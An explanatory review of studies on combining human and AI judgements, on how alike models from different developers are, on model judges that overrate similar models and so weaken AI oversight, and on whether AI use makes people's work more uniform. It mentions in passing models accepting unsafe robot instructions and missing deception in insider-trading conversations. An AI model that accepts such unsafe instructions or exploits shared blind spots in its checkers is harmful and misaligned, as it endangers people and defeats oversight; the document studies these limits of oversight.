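An individual who chooses five features scores the number of correct choices minus the number with the right feature but the wrong direction, all divided by five. Random guesses score 0 on average. To score a crowd, the researchers averaged its members' lists and used the same formula. Suppose two people make the same three correct choices and two irrelevant ones each, so that each person scores 0.6. If their irrelevant choices are the same, their average also scores 0.6. If those choices are all different, each carries less weight in the average than the shared correct ones, and the score rises to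 0.67.

The table gives the results for all four tasks. A $p$ value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its $p$ value is below 0.05.

| Task | People, individually | Models, individually | $p$ | Human crowd | Model crowd | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.820 | 0.584 | 0.475 | 0.023 |
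| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.026 | 0.731 | 0.693 | 0.206 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | <0.001 | 0.348 | 0.528 | 0.174 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.856 | −0.009 | −0.017 | 1.000 |

Individually, the models clearly beat the average scientist on two tasks and tied on the other two. Averaging predictions helped people more than the models on the first three tasks. On single features for race, for example, it added 0.173 to the people's score and 0.059 to the models'. The people's predictions were 86 per cent more varied on average, which fits the explanation that more of their errors cancelled out.

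But only one of the four crowd comparisons significantly favours people. The researchers had not planned the crowd analysis before they collected the data, and with four comparisons, one $p$ value of 0.023 is fairly weak evidence. The human crowd was also larger, although it kept its lead on single features when the researchers compared crowds of equal size. Nine of the 25 models were versions of ChatGPT, and several were the same model on different settings, so the model crowd had less variety than its size suggests.

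The last row shows what happens when everyone shares a mistake. Many contributors thought that having more female authors would matter most in social science journals and would make a discussion of inequality more likely. Every person and model that chose this pair for the gender task got the direction wrong, so averaging their answers could not have corrected the error.

The researchers suggest that several people with one strong AI might do better than a team of only people, only models, or one person with many models, but they did not test any mixed teams. Such a team would also have to choose its theories carefully. Judges who did not know who had written each theory rated the models' theories higher and tended to favor longer ones, but length was not reliably linked to accurate predictions. A team that picked whichever theory looked best would often drop the human ones without gaining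 accuracy.

### Why some combinations succeed

Earlier research also gave mixed results. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mostly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed more promise. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used much weaker systems than today's, so the averages are mainly of historical interest, but relative skill still matters a lot.

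In one dataset from the study by Shi and colleagues, the same people answered the same 240 fact-lookup questions with two different AI partners. People were right 80.4 per cent of the time and Sonnet 81.2 per cent. Taking the more confident side's answer gained 4.6 points over Sonnet alone, one of the best results in the study. Gemini was right 89.2 per cent of the time, and pairing people with it gained only 0.4 points over Gemini alone, which could easily be chance.

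In one extreme case, a forecasting tournament, neither crowds nor teams of people and AI beat the best language model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared forecasts for 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models compared every project with every other and predicted which would raise more. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the outcome at 0.74, while the human results ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

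We can work out why an average would struggle here. If two rankings correlate with the outcome at $a$ and $b$, and with each other at $c$, their average correlates with the outcome at

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

If the model scores 0.74 and a person at the top of the human range scores 0.45, averaging their rankings beats the model only if $c$ is below about 0.29. Two rankings that both track the outcome will usually agree more than that. For a person who scores 0.04, $c$ would have to be below −0.44, which means the person would have to disagree systematically with the model. Giving the person's ranking a smaller weight is easier to justify, because some positive weight helps whenever $c$ is below $b/a$, which is 0.61 for the better person. But nobody knows the right weight in advance, and the gain may be tiny.

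The tournament set a demanding standard, because no one could have known before the projects closed which model would do best. A firm that had picked a weaker model might have gained more from its managers. With only 30 projects, luck may also have affected how the models ranked.

"AI" is not one level of skill, even on a single task. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked editors and editorial board members of management journals to sort 120 research ideas into four tiers, according to the standing of the journal that later published the work. A majority vote of these experts was right 41.6 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. Eleven leading language models averaged 31.1 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A small model trained on past publications got 59.2 per cent. An editor would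 therefore be the stronger partner of a general chatbot and the weaker partner of the specialised model, on the same ideas. (A journal's standing is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, so the trained model may partly have learned the field's fashions.)

The specialised model was also more confident when it was right, and Gong and colleagues propose leaving the confident cases to the model and sending the rest to people. But a model's low confidence about an idea is no evidence that a person will judge it well. In tests by Shi and colleagues, when Sonnet's five attempts at a question disagreed, people did better than Sonnet on cultural questions but worse on logic and reasoning questions. Among the cases where only one side was right, people were right in 33 of 50 on cultural questions and 11 of 28 on logic and reasoning questions.

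Agreement between a person and an AI system is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers, as a diagnosis does. In 2025 Nikolas Zöller and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that mixed groups of doctors and language models diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of doctors or groups of models. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they will both be right 36 per cent of the time and both wrong 16 per cent, so when they agree they are right 69 per cent of the time. If there are instead 20 equally likely wrong diagnoses, they will agree on a wrong one only 0.8 per cent of the time, so when they agree they are right 98 per cent of the time. Real mistakes cluster on a few plausible diagnoses, so the true advantage is smaller.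 Many oversight questions have yes-or-no answers, so a person and an AI system that agree may easily have made the same mistake.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed in 2022, in the same journal, that a good method of combining judgements can make use of a weaker partner. They combined the labels that people and image classifiers gave to distorted pictures, taking into account how confident each was. A person and a classifier could do better together than two people or two classifiers, even if one was less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy wasn't too large. The less correlated their judgements were, the larger that gap could be. Byun and Wilder's limit on shared error is a similar condition for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is.

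Combining people and AI systems is most likely to help when both are about equally good at the task and something in their answers indicates who is right. Showing people the AI's answer first can destroy both their independence and the signal needed to choose between the answers later.

### As AI pulls ahead

A better model leaves people fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. The next table uses the results of Shi and colleagues to project what would happen if Sonnet improved but people were still right on 36.7 per cent of the items it gets wrong and wrong on 23.7 per cent of the items it gets right.

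| Model's accuracy | Only people right | Only the model right | People's share of these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 80% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 28% |
| 95% | 1.8% | 22.5% | 8% |

At 95 per cent, even a perfect rule could gain only 1.8 points, and it would have to find the one case in 13 where the person's answer should be chosen. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. There is even less to gain if a stronger model's remaining mistakes are ones that people also make, but there may be more if the model keeps a few odd failures that anyone can spot.

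The robot tasks are a small real example. Gemini scored 83.6 per cent on them and Sonnet 78.3. People correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, but only 20 that Gemini accepted. They also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted and 14 that Gemini accepted. Asking people therefore corrected fewer than half as many mistakes with Gemini as with Sonnet, but introduced about as many new ones.

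Whether that is a reason to stop asking them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accuracy counts a wrongly refused chore and a house fire as one error each. If the robot had refused whenever either people or Gemini objected, it would have avoided 20 more unsafe actions but wrongly refused 14 more chores, a trade many owners would accept. This rule doesn't require anyone to know which side is right, but it helps only where people catch dangers that the model misses. In the insider-trading conversations, people caught no deception that Sonnet had missed, so the same rule would only have added two false alarms to Sonnet's.

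People may also be able to check answers that they could not have produced. For example, someone who can't write a program can still see that it crashes. Shi and colleagues suggest that, as models surpass their supervisors, useful help may have to consist of evidence, tests or smaller questions whose answers a person can verify. Their experiments don't establish whether this would work with systems far more capable than people. Dividing a task into steps also doesn't by itself make the steps checkable, as Gemini's smaller questions showed.

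If reviewers always work with AI help, their employer will gradually become unable to tell whether they still contribute anything, because their answers will agree with the model's whether or not the model is right. To find out, the employer would need some reviewers to keep answering a sample of cases without AI, and someone to establish the right answers independently. Both are expensive, and they will look more wasteful as the model improves.

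## How alike models from different developers are

An employer who finds human reviewers too expensive might use one company's model to check another's, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers have compared models from different developers on requests with many good answers and on questions with one right answer, and most conclude that the models are strikingly alike. Critics reply that much of this likeness depends on the researchers' choice of baseline.

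### Metaphors, mottos and uses for a fork

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 requests with no single right answer from real conversations with GPT-4. More than half asked for creative writing, and about 15 per cent asked for ideas. They gave each model 100 of these requests, 50 times each, at settings that make answers quite random, and compared the answers using text embeddings.

Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, on a scale where 1 means identical and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, but both were versions of Qwen, from one company.

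In the best-known example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional map of the answers' embeddings showed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". One version of the paper says that the answers form "just two primary clusters", while another more cautiously describes two visually prominent regions on the map.

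Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same requests, so these results don't show whether people's answers would vary more. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. One test asks for unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork. Another gives a starting word, such as "candle", and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the next, for up to 20 words. The third asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers, where 0 means identical.

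| Test | Two people | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Chain of words | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.819 | 0.665 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people. On the unusual-uses task, for example, the models scored 0.711 for originality and the people 0.696. Testing a single model would therefore not reveal the problem, which would appear only when many people used such models.

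Models might seem alike only because they phrase their lists in the same way. Wenger and Kenett reworded the request until the models' answers were about as short as people's, then compared only one-word uses. The gap between people and models fell from 0.28 to 0.14 but did not close. Telling the models that a top creativity score would earn them $200 raised their average distance only to 0.576. In tests for *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models still clustered around digital technology.

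In a further test of unusual uses, the average distance was 0.445 between models from different companies and 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama. The comparison is rough because it covers so few models, but it suggests that using chatbots from several companies adds little variety.

### The comparison in 13 languages

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took 390 requests in 13 languages from a collection in which about three volunteers had answered each request. They gave the same requests to 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The average similarity between two answers to the same request was 0.750 for models and 0.657 for people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque.

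Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the average pair of people. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherently outside English. That made their answers differ, but it isn't a kind of diversity worth preserving.

The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's. Two long answers that each cover all the usual points tend to resemble each other more than two short ones that each pick a single point. Davey and colleagues checked for this by cutting every answer to 500 characters, and they also tried two other embedding programs and a count of shared letter sequences. But they applied these checks only to repeated answers from a single model, which remained more alike than different people's answers in all 13 languages. For pairs of different models, they report only full-length results from one embedding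 program, so the gap of 0.093 between models and people could shrink under the same checks.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of comparing texts, because researchers only have to check whether two models chose the same option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The table shows how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

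| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or built on the same base, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Outsiders may not know how closely some models are related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

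Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options can attract more models than others. If a question has three wrong options, which attract 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the models that get it wrong, two models that err independently will choose the same option 54 per cent of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). That is not far below the 60 per cent on HELM.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that adjusts for the models' accuracy and also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option. If two models give the right option average probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each question has $k$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

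$$p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}$$

If two models each have an accuracy of 0.7 on questions with four options, the agreement expected by chance is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa, so two such models that agree 76 per cent of the time score 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped, especially among models trained to follow instructions. This fits the argument that post-training makes models converge. If the trend has continued, the best models would be the least useful for checking one another. But these were open models from early 2025 or before, and comparing weaker and stronger models from one period gives only indirect evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

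### Forecasts that miss together

In the study of 568 forecasting questions mentioned earlier, Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet correlated at 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini at 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect one oracle with some noise, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

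All the events had been decided before Spiro asked the models about them, so the training data may have included some of the outcomes. To check for this, Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions that all three models got right with near certainty. Excluding these questions raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the correlation.

A bigger problem, as with the ForecastBench results, is that errors measured this way can correlate even when forecasters share no mistaken belief. Suppose that half of all events happen, and that two forecasters each independently choose at random between 80 and 40 per cent for events that will happen, and between 60 and 20 per cent for events that won't. Both are too low on the events that happen and too high on those that don't, so their errors correlate at 0.8. Their average squared error is 0.20, only a little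 higher than the real models'.

A correlation of 0.77 may therefore reflect little more than the three models being about equally unsure. The human range of 0.1 to 0.3 can't serve as a baseline, because it comes from different questions. Spiro could remove most of the effect by correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the example, both correlations would be zero.

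Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to follow the models. Of the questions, which came from the public forecasting site Metaculus, 179 were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Over that period, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd was also moving towards the actual outcomes, which the models partly predicted. After adjusting for this, the crowd moved only about 0.2 percentage points further towards the models for every ten points of gap between them, which could easily be chance.

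This is weak evidence that forecasters were unaffected. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that it would take about 500 such questions to detect it reliably. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models, so they have less reason than most people to copy them.

### Models that mark each other's answers

Companies and researchers often have one model mark another's answers, because people are slow and expensive. Mistakes that the two models share distort the marks. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. It gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the 20 questions that both get wrong, so it receives 72 marks instead of 60. A stronger model gets all of those 80 right and ten more. The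 judge marks those ten as wrong but accepts six shared mistakes, so the stronger model receives 86 marks instead of 90. The measured gap between the two models is 14 marks, while the true gap is 30.

In the leaderboard results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, each model used as a judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues had language models judge written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

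Across nine judge models, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it scored averaged 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble an accurate judge and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues say they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Still, choosing a judge from a different company than the model being evaluated does not guarantee that the judge is neutral.

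Differences between models also seem to help when one trains another, perhaps because a model can correct fewer of another's mistakes if it makes the same ones. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples and then trained larger models on those labels. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had agreed less beforehand, even after allowing for the difference in their accuracy.

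### How many metaphors for time?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenge the evidence about open-ended answers, starting with the metaphors for time. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also analysed 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the models in the original study.

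The two clusters are largely a product of the map. A flat map of the new answers keeps at most 41 per cent of the variation in their embeddings, so answers that are far apart can appear side by side. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to fuller versions of the embeddings, for time and eleven other topics, and found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. This rules out a neat division into two, but the range is too wide for the exact number to mean much.

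They then had a language model record what each answer compared time to. Some answers contained several metaphors, so an answer could count more than once.

| Time compared to | New answers | Answers from the original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

These figures correct the description of the result but support the concern behind it, because four in five answers mention a river, which is less varied than an even split between rivers and weavers. Among the new answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 per cent used a river. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics, so it is an extreme example.

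### When is a score of 0.8 high?

The more general objection is that Jiang and colleagues' baseline was answers to unrelated requests. The answers they studied look extremely similar by comparison, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a form and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they decided whether two ideas were different.

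To see how this affects the scale, suppose that two answers have a similarity of 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.71 if they don't. Suppose also that some fraction of the answers compare time to a river, and each of the rest has an idea of its own.

| Share of river answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Half | 0.745 |
| Four-fifths | 0.80 |
| All | 0.85 |

Every row looks like conformity compared with the median of 0.11 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for unrelated requests, even the row in which no two answers share an idea. Complete variety and complete sameness are only 0.14 apart on the scale. The similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different companies' models fall almost entirely within that range, so a difference of a few hundredths matters a great deal.

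Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas also exceed that threshold. Among the original pairs, 61 per cent exceeded it, two to three times that rate, so some of the effect remains. However, the 61 per cent comes from repeated answers by the same model. The remaining effect is therefore evidence that single models repeat themselves, and much weaker evidence about whether different developers' models are alike.

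In another of the original measurements, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to the same request, picked out the 50 most similar, and found that about eight different models had written them. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinctive way of answering, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is well below 22, but nobody knows what number 25 human writers would produce.

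A similarity score above the baseline for pairs with different ideas doesn't prove that models are too alike, either. That baseline excludes every pair that shares an idea, and any group of people would produce some of those. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that do the same may be reproducing a human habit.

The human answers that Davey and colleagues used provide a human baseline, because the studies used the same main embedding program. If unrelated answers have a similarity score of 0.11, two people's answers to the same request 0.657, and two models' answers 0.750, then about 85 per cent of the models' apparent likeness comes from answering the same request in roughly the way people do. The remaining difference between models and people is real but much smaller. This estimate is rough because the requests and languages differ between the studies.

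### Hard questions or shared habits?

With right-or-wrong questions, the dispute is about question difficulty. In the earlier example with 55 easy questions and 45 hard ones, difficulty alone produced an error correlation of 0.52.

Jo and colleagues examined how much this matters on the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. The probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

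$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how strongly success on it depends on ability. The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In this null model, the models answer independently once we know these quantities. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, which also lets the method allow for tempting wrong options.

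When Jo and colleagues assumed that all items were equally difficult, the models' errors were strongly correlated. The correlations shrank substantially once they let difficulty vary, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also checked for difficulty and found models only slightly more alike on harder questions. But they were examining why agreement rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues' result is about the amount of excess agreement.

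The analyst has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide habits the models share. Finding few shared habits therefore doesn't show that the models have few in common.

Suppose three models are copies of one another, and all three fail the same 20 questions out of 100. An analyst who ignores question difficulty would expect three independent models, each with a 20 per cent failure rate, to almost never all fail the same question, so the copies would stand out. An analyst who estimates difficulty from these three models alone would conclude that the 20 questions are impossible and the other 80 trivial. Any model would fail impossible questions, so the copies' agreement would not look unusual.

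Adding seven independent models that each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly makes the copies' shared failures detectable again. On average, 5.6 of the ten models then get each of the 20 questions right, so the estimated chance of failing one is 44 per cent.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of failing one of the 20 | Expected failures by all three copies | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 20% | 0.2 | 20 |
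| Difficulty, from the three copies | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Difficulty, from all ten models | 44% | 1.7 | 20 |

Jo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have almost nothing in common beyond their ability, although they probably share much of their design and training. The estimated excess agreement among them rose as the researchers added models from other companies. Similarly, 40 models of one simple type, which the researchers had trained to predict people's incomes, looked unrelated until the researchers added models of other types.

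More data of the same kind can't settle the dispute. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement, however close. They therefore want analysts to state and defend which kinds of agreement they consider expected, then repeat the calculation with several reasonable null models and investigate why any results differ.

### What stands, and what would settle more

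For many purposes it doesn't matter why two models fail together. Whether they miss a question because it is hard or because they share a bias, the second model is useless for checking the first, and a judge that makes the same mistake will still accept the wrong answer. So the practical findings about matching mistakes and distorted marks hold whichever null model one prefers. The reason does matter for fixing the problem. Hard questions call for a better model, but if the models share biases, one with different training might help even if it is no more accurate.

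On Hugging Face's leaderboard, Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the excess agreement is real. The models fell into two groups that seemed to match their families and contributors rather than strengths in particular subjects. Likeness between related models is less surprising than likeness between unrelated ones. For HELM, which consists of commercial models, they could not tell whether the models are independent or so uniform that the method cannot detect their uniformity.

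Human answers can help separate these explanations. In Shi and colleagues' oversight tasks, models from two companies shared more errors with each other than people shared with a model. If the errors overlapped only because some questions were hard for everybody, the two overlaps should be about equal. Noise in the human answers may account for part of the gap, but the models probably also share some weaknesses that people don't have. A larger study could give several hundred people the same tests as the models and include their answers when estimating difficulty. It could also add models that different teams trained from scratch on separate text, without using other models' outputs. If leading models still agreed more than any reasonable null model predicted, difficulty would no longer be a plausible explanation.

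For open-ended requests, researchers most need many more human answers. Davey and colleagues used three people per request, which is enough to estimate average similarity over hundreds of requests, but not to show how common the most popular idea is or how many rare ones there are. Fifty people per request would match the number of answers that researchers usually collect from each model. The people and the models would need the same length limit, and readers would have to sort the answers by idea, since embeddings separate ideas poorly. If 80 per cent of people also compared time to a river, the models would only be as conventional as people are, whereas if 20 per cent did, the models would have lost most of the human variety.

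Answers that people wrote without AI are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Researchers could instead test people in person, without access to AI, or use answers from before ChatGPT. Wenger and Kenett had such older answers for all three of their tests, and found them roughly as varied as the answers from people they had recruited online.

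## Whether using AI makes people think alike

The difference between people and AI can also shrink if people who use AI come to write, judge or reason as it does. If they all use similar systems, they will then become more like one another. Sourati and colleagues argue in an article published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026 that this is already happening. There is reasonable evidence that AI makes what people produce somewhat more alike, but very little about whether it changes how they think.

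### From models to people and back

According to this argument, AI makes people think alike through a feedback loop. Models learn from text that contains far more from some cultures and social groups than others, and training strengthens whatever is common in it. Hundreds of millions of people then use a handful of these models, and often accept a suggestion because it is good enough. The models' style starts to look like the correct one, even to people who don't use AI. Developers then train new models on the resulting text, so those models start from narrower material.

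The first part of the loop has the best support. In one set of tests that Sourati and colleagues cite, researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times, at a setting that made its answers quite random. Its answers still varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and were closest to those of people in rich Western countries. There is also some evidence that people settle for adequate suggestions. Sourati and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dang and colleagues in which people writing with a model tended to pick from the continuations it offered instead of giving it explicit instructions.

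Models can also shift opinions. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an assistant set up to favour one side. They tended to take that side in their text, and their answers to a later survey shifted toward it. This influence would make people more alike only if most assistants leaned in the same direction. If half praised social media and half condemned it, they could push people apart.

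The later links have less support. Sourati told the University of Southern California in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that he would feel pressure to conform if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. Experiments show that models lose variety when they train on machine-written text, but Sourati and colleagues cite no experiment that follows the whole loop from a model to its users' writing and back into a new model.

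AI might do more to make people think alike than schools, books or search engines, which also spread common ideas. A reader has to understand a method and adapt it before using it, and people adapt it differently, whereas a language model does the reasoning itself and delivers the result. But this could also limit AI's effect on how people think. Someone who copies an answer without learning how the model reached it may go on reasoning as before, even though their work now resembles other people's.

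### The 293 story writers

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask the model for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

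The table compares both groups that could use AI with the writers who worked alone. Similarity is how close a story's text embedding is to the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Ideas on offer | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Up 5.4% | Up 3.7% | Up 0.87 points |
| Up to five | Up 8.1% | Up 9.0% | Up 0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here meant how suitable the story was for its readers and how likely it was to become a published book. The increases in similarity were about a tenth of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was only 8.1 points.

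Doshi and Hauser also compared each story with an AI idea, either the first one the writer received or, for writers who had not used the model, a random one on the same topic. The stories of writers with access to AI were more than four points closer to these ideas, so the writers had evidently built on what they read. Since their stories also became more alike, the model's ideas must have had something in common. Writers who could request five ideas took 2.55 on average, yet their stories converged about as much as those of writers who could request one, so requesting more ideas from the same model apparently did little to restore variety.

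The benefits went mostly to the less creative writers, as measured by an earlier test in which they named ten unrelated words. Access to five of the model's ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7 per cent, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model while readers get a narrower range of stories, which the writers couldn't notice because each saw only their own story.

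### Indian writers and American suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, examined how much AI suggestions change people's writing and in which direction. They gave 118 Indian and American participants writing tasks designed to bring out cultural practices and values, and randomly assigned them to write with or without AI suggestions as they typed.

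When Indian participants used the suggestions, their essays became more like American ones. Their essays on subjects such as food made fewer references to regional rituals and shared symbols. Indian participants also had to do more work than Americans to get a similar benefit from the suggestions, perhaps because they had to correct or reject them more often.

*Is AI Making Culture and Cognition More Alike?* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a *Nature* feature, adds that writing also became more similar within each country, and that descriptions of festivals such as Diwali became generic. A mixed population can therefore lose variety in two ways at once, as members of each group become more alike and as the groups themselves become more alike. A study of Americans alone would not have shown the convergence between groups.

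Random assignment makes this good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote. It is weaker evidence that they changed what people believed or valued, because an Indian writer can accept a bland sentence about Diwali and still know how her family celebrates it.

### What the pooled results show

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies, found that AI use made people's work more alike by 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a piece made with AI would be closer to other people's work than an unaided piece about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small but statistically significant, and found that publication bias did not explain it.

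An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a larger loss of diversity, about 0.86 standard deviations. It covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but only four of the studies contributed to that figure, so the newer estimate is probably better.

The size of the effect varies by task. According to the longer preprint of the newer analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), the effect was stronger when people proposed solutions to a defined problem than when they answered very open questions. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the examples of improving public transport and listing creative uses for a paperclip, respectively. This is worrying because ideas at work usually have to solve a defined problem.

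The analysis also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These comparisons are less reliable than experiments because other things changed over the same period. Most of the evidence is about text, so it may not apply to other media such as music.

### When AI ideas add variety

At least one large experiment found that seeing AI ideas made people's own ideas more varied as a group. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed people example ideas and then asked them to think of a new use for an everyday object. Some people saw AI ideas mixed with human ones. Seeing the AI ideas did not change the average creativity of their own ideas.

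The two experiments had different control groups. Doshi and Hauser's control group had no help, while the control group in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment saw other people's ideas, and examples of any kind can limit what someone thinks of next. AI ideas could therefore reduce variety compared with working alone but increase it compared with reading other people's suggestions. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants also saw AI ideas without asking for them, as someone might on a social media site, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for a starting point and got it from one source.

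A simple calculation shows how ideas that are all rather alike can still add variety. Measure a group's variety by the average squared distance of its ideas from their centre. Call this $V_p$ for people's ideas and $V_a$ for AI ideas, let $D$ be the distance between the two centres, and let $q$ be the share of ideas that come from AI. The variety of the whole collection is

$$V = (1-q)V_p + qV_a + q(1-q)D^2$$

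Suppose that people's ideas have a variety of 1, AI ideas have only half as much, and $D^2$ is 1.

| Share of AI ideas | Variety of the collection |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 1.06 |
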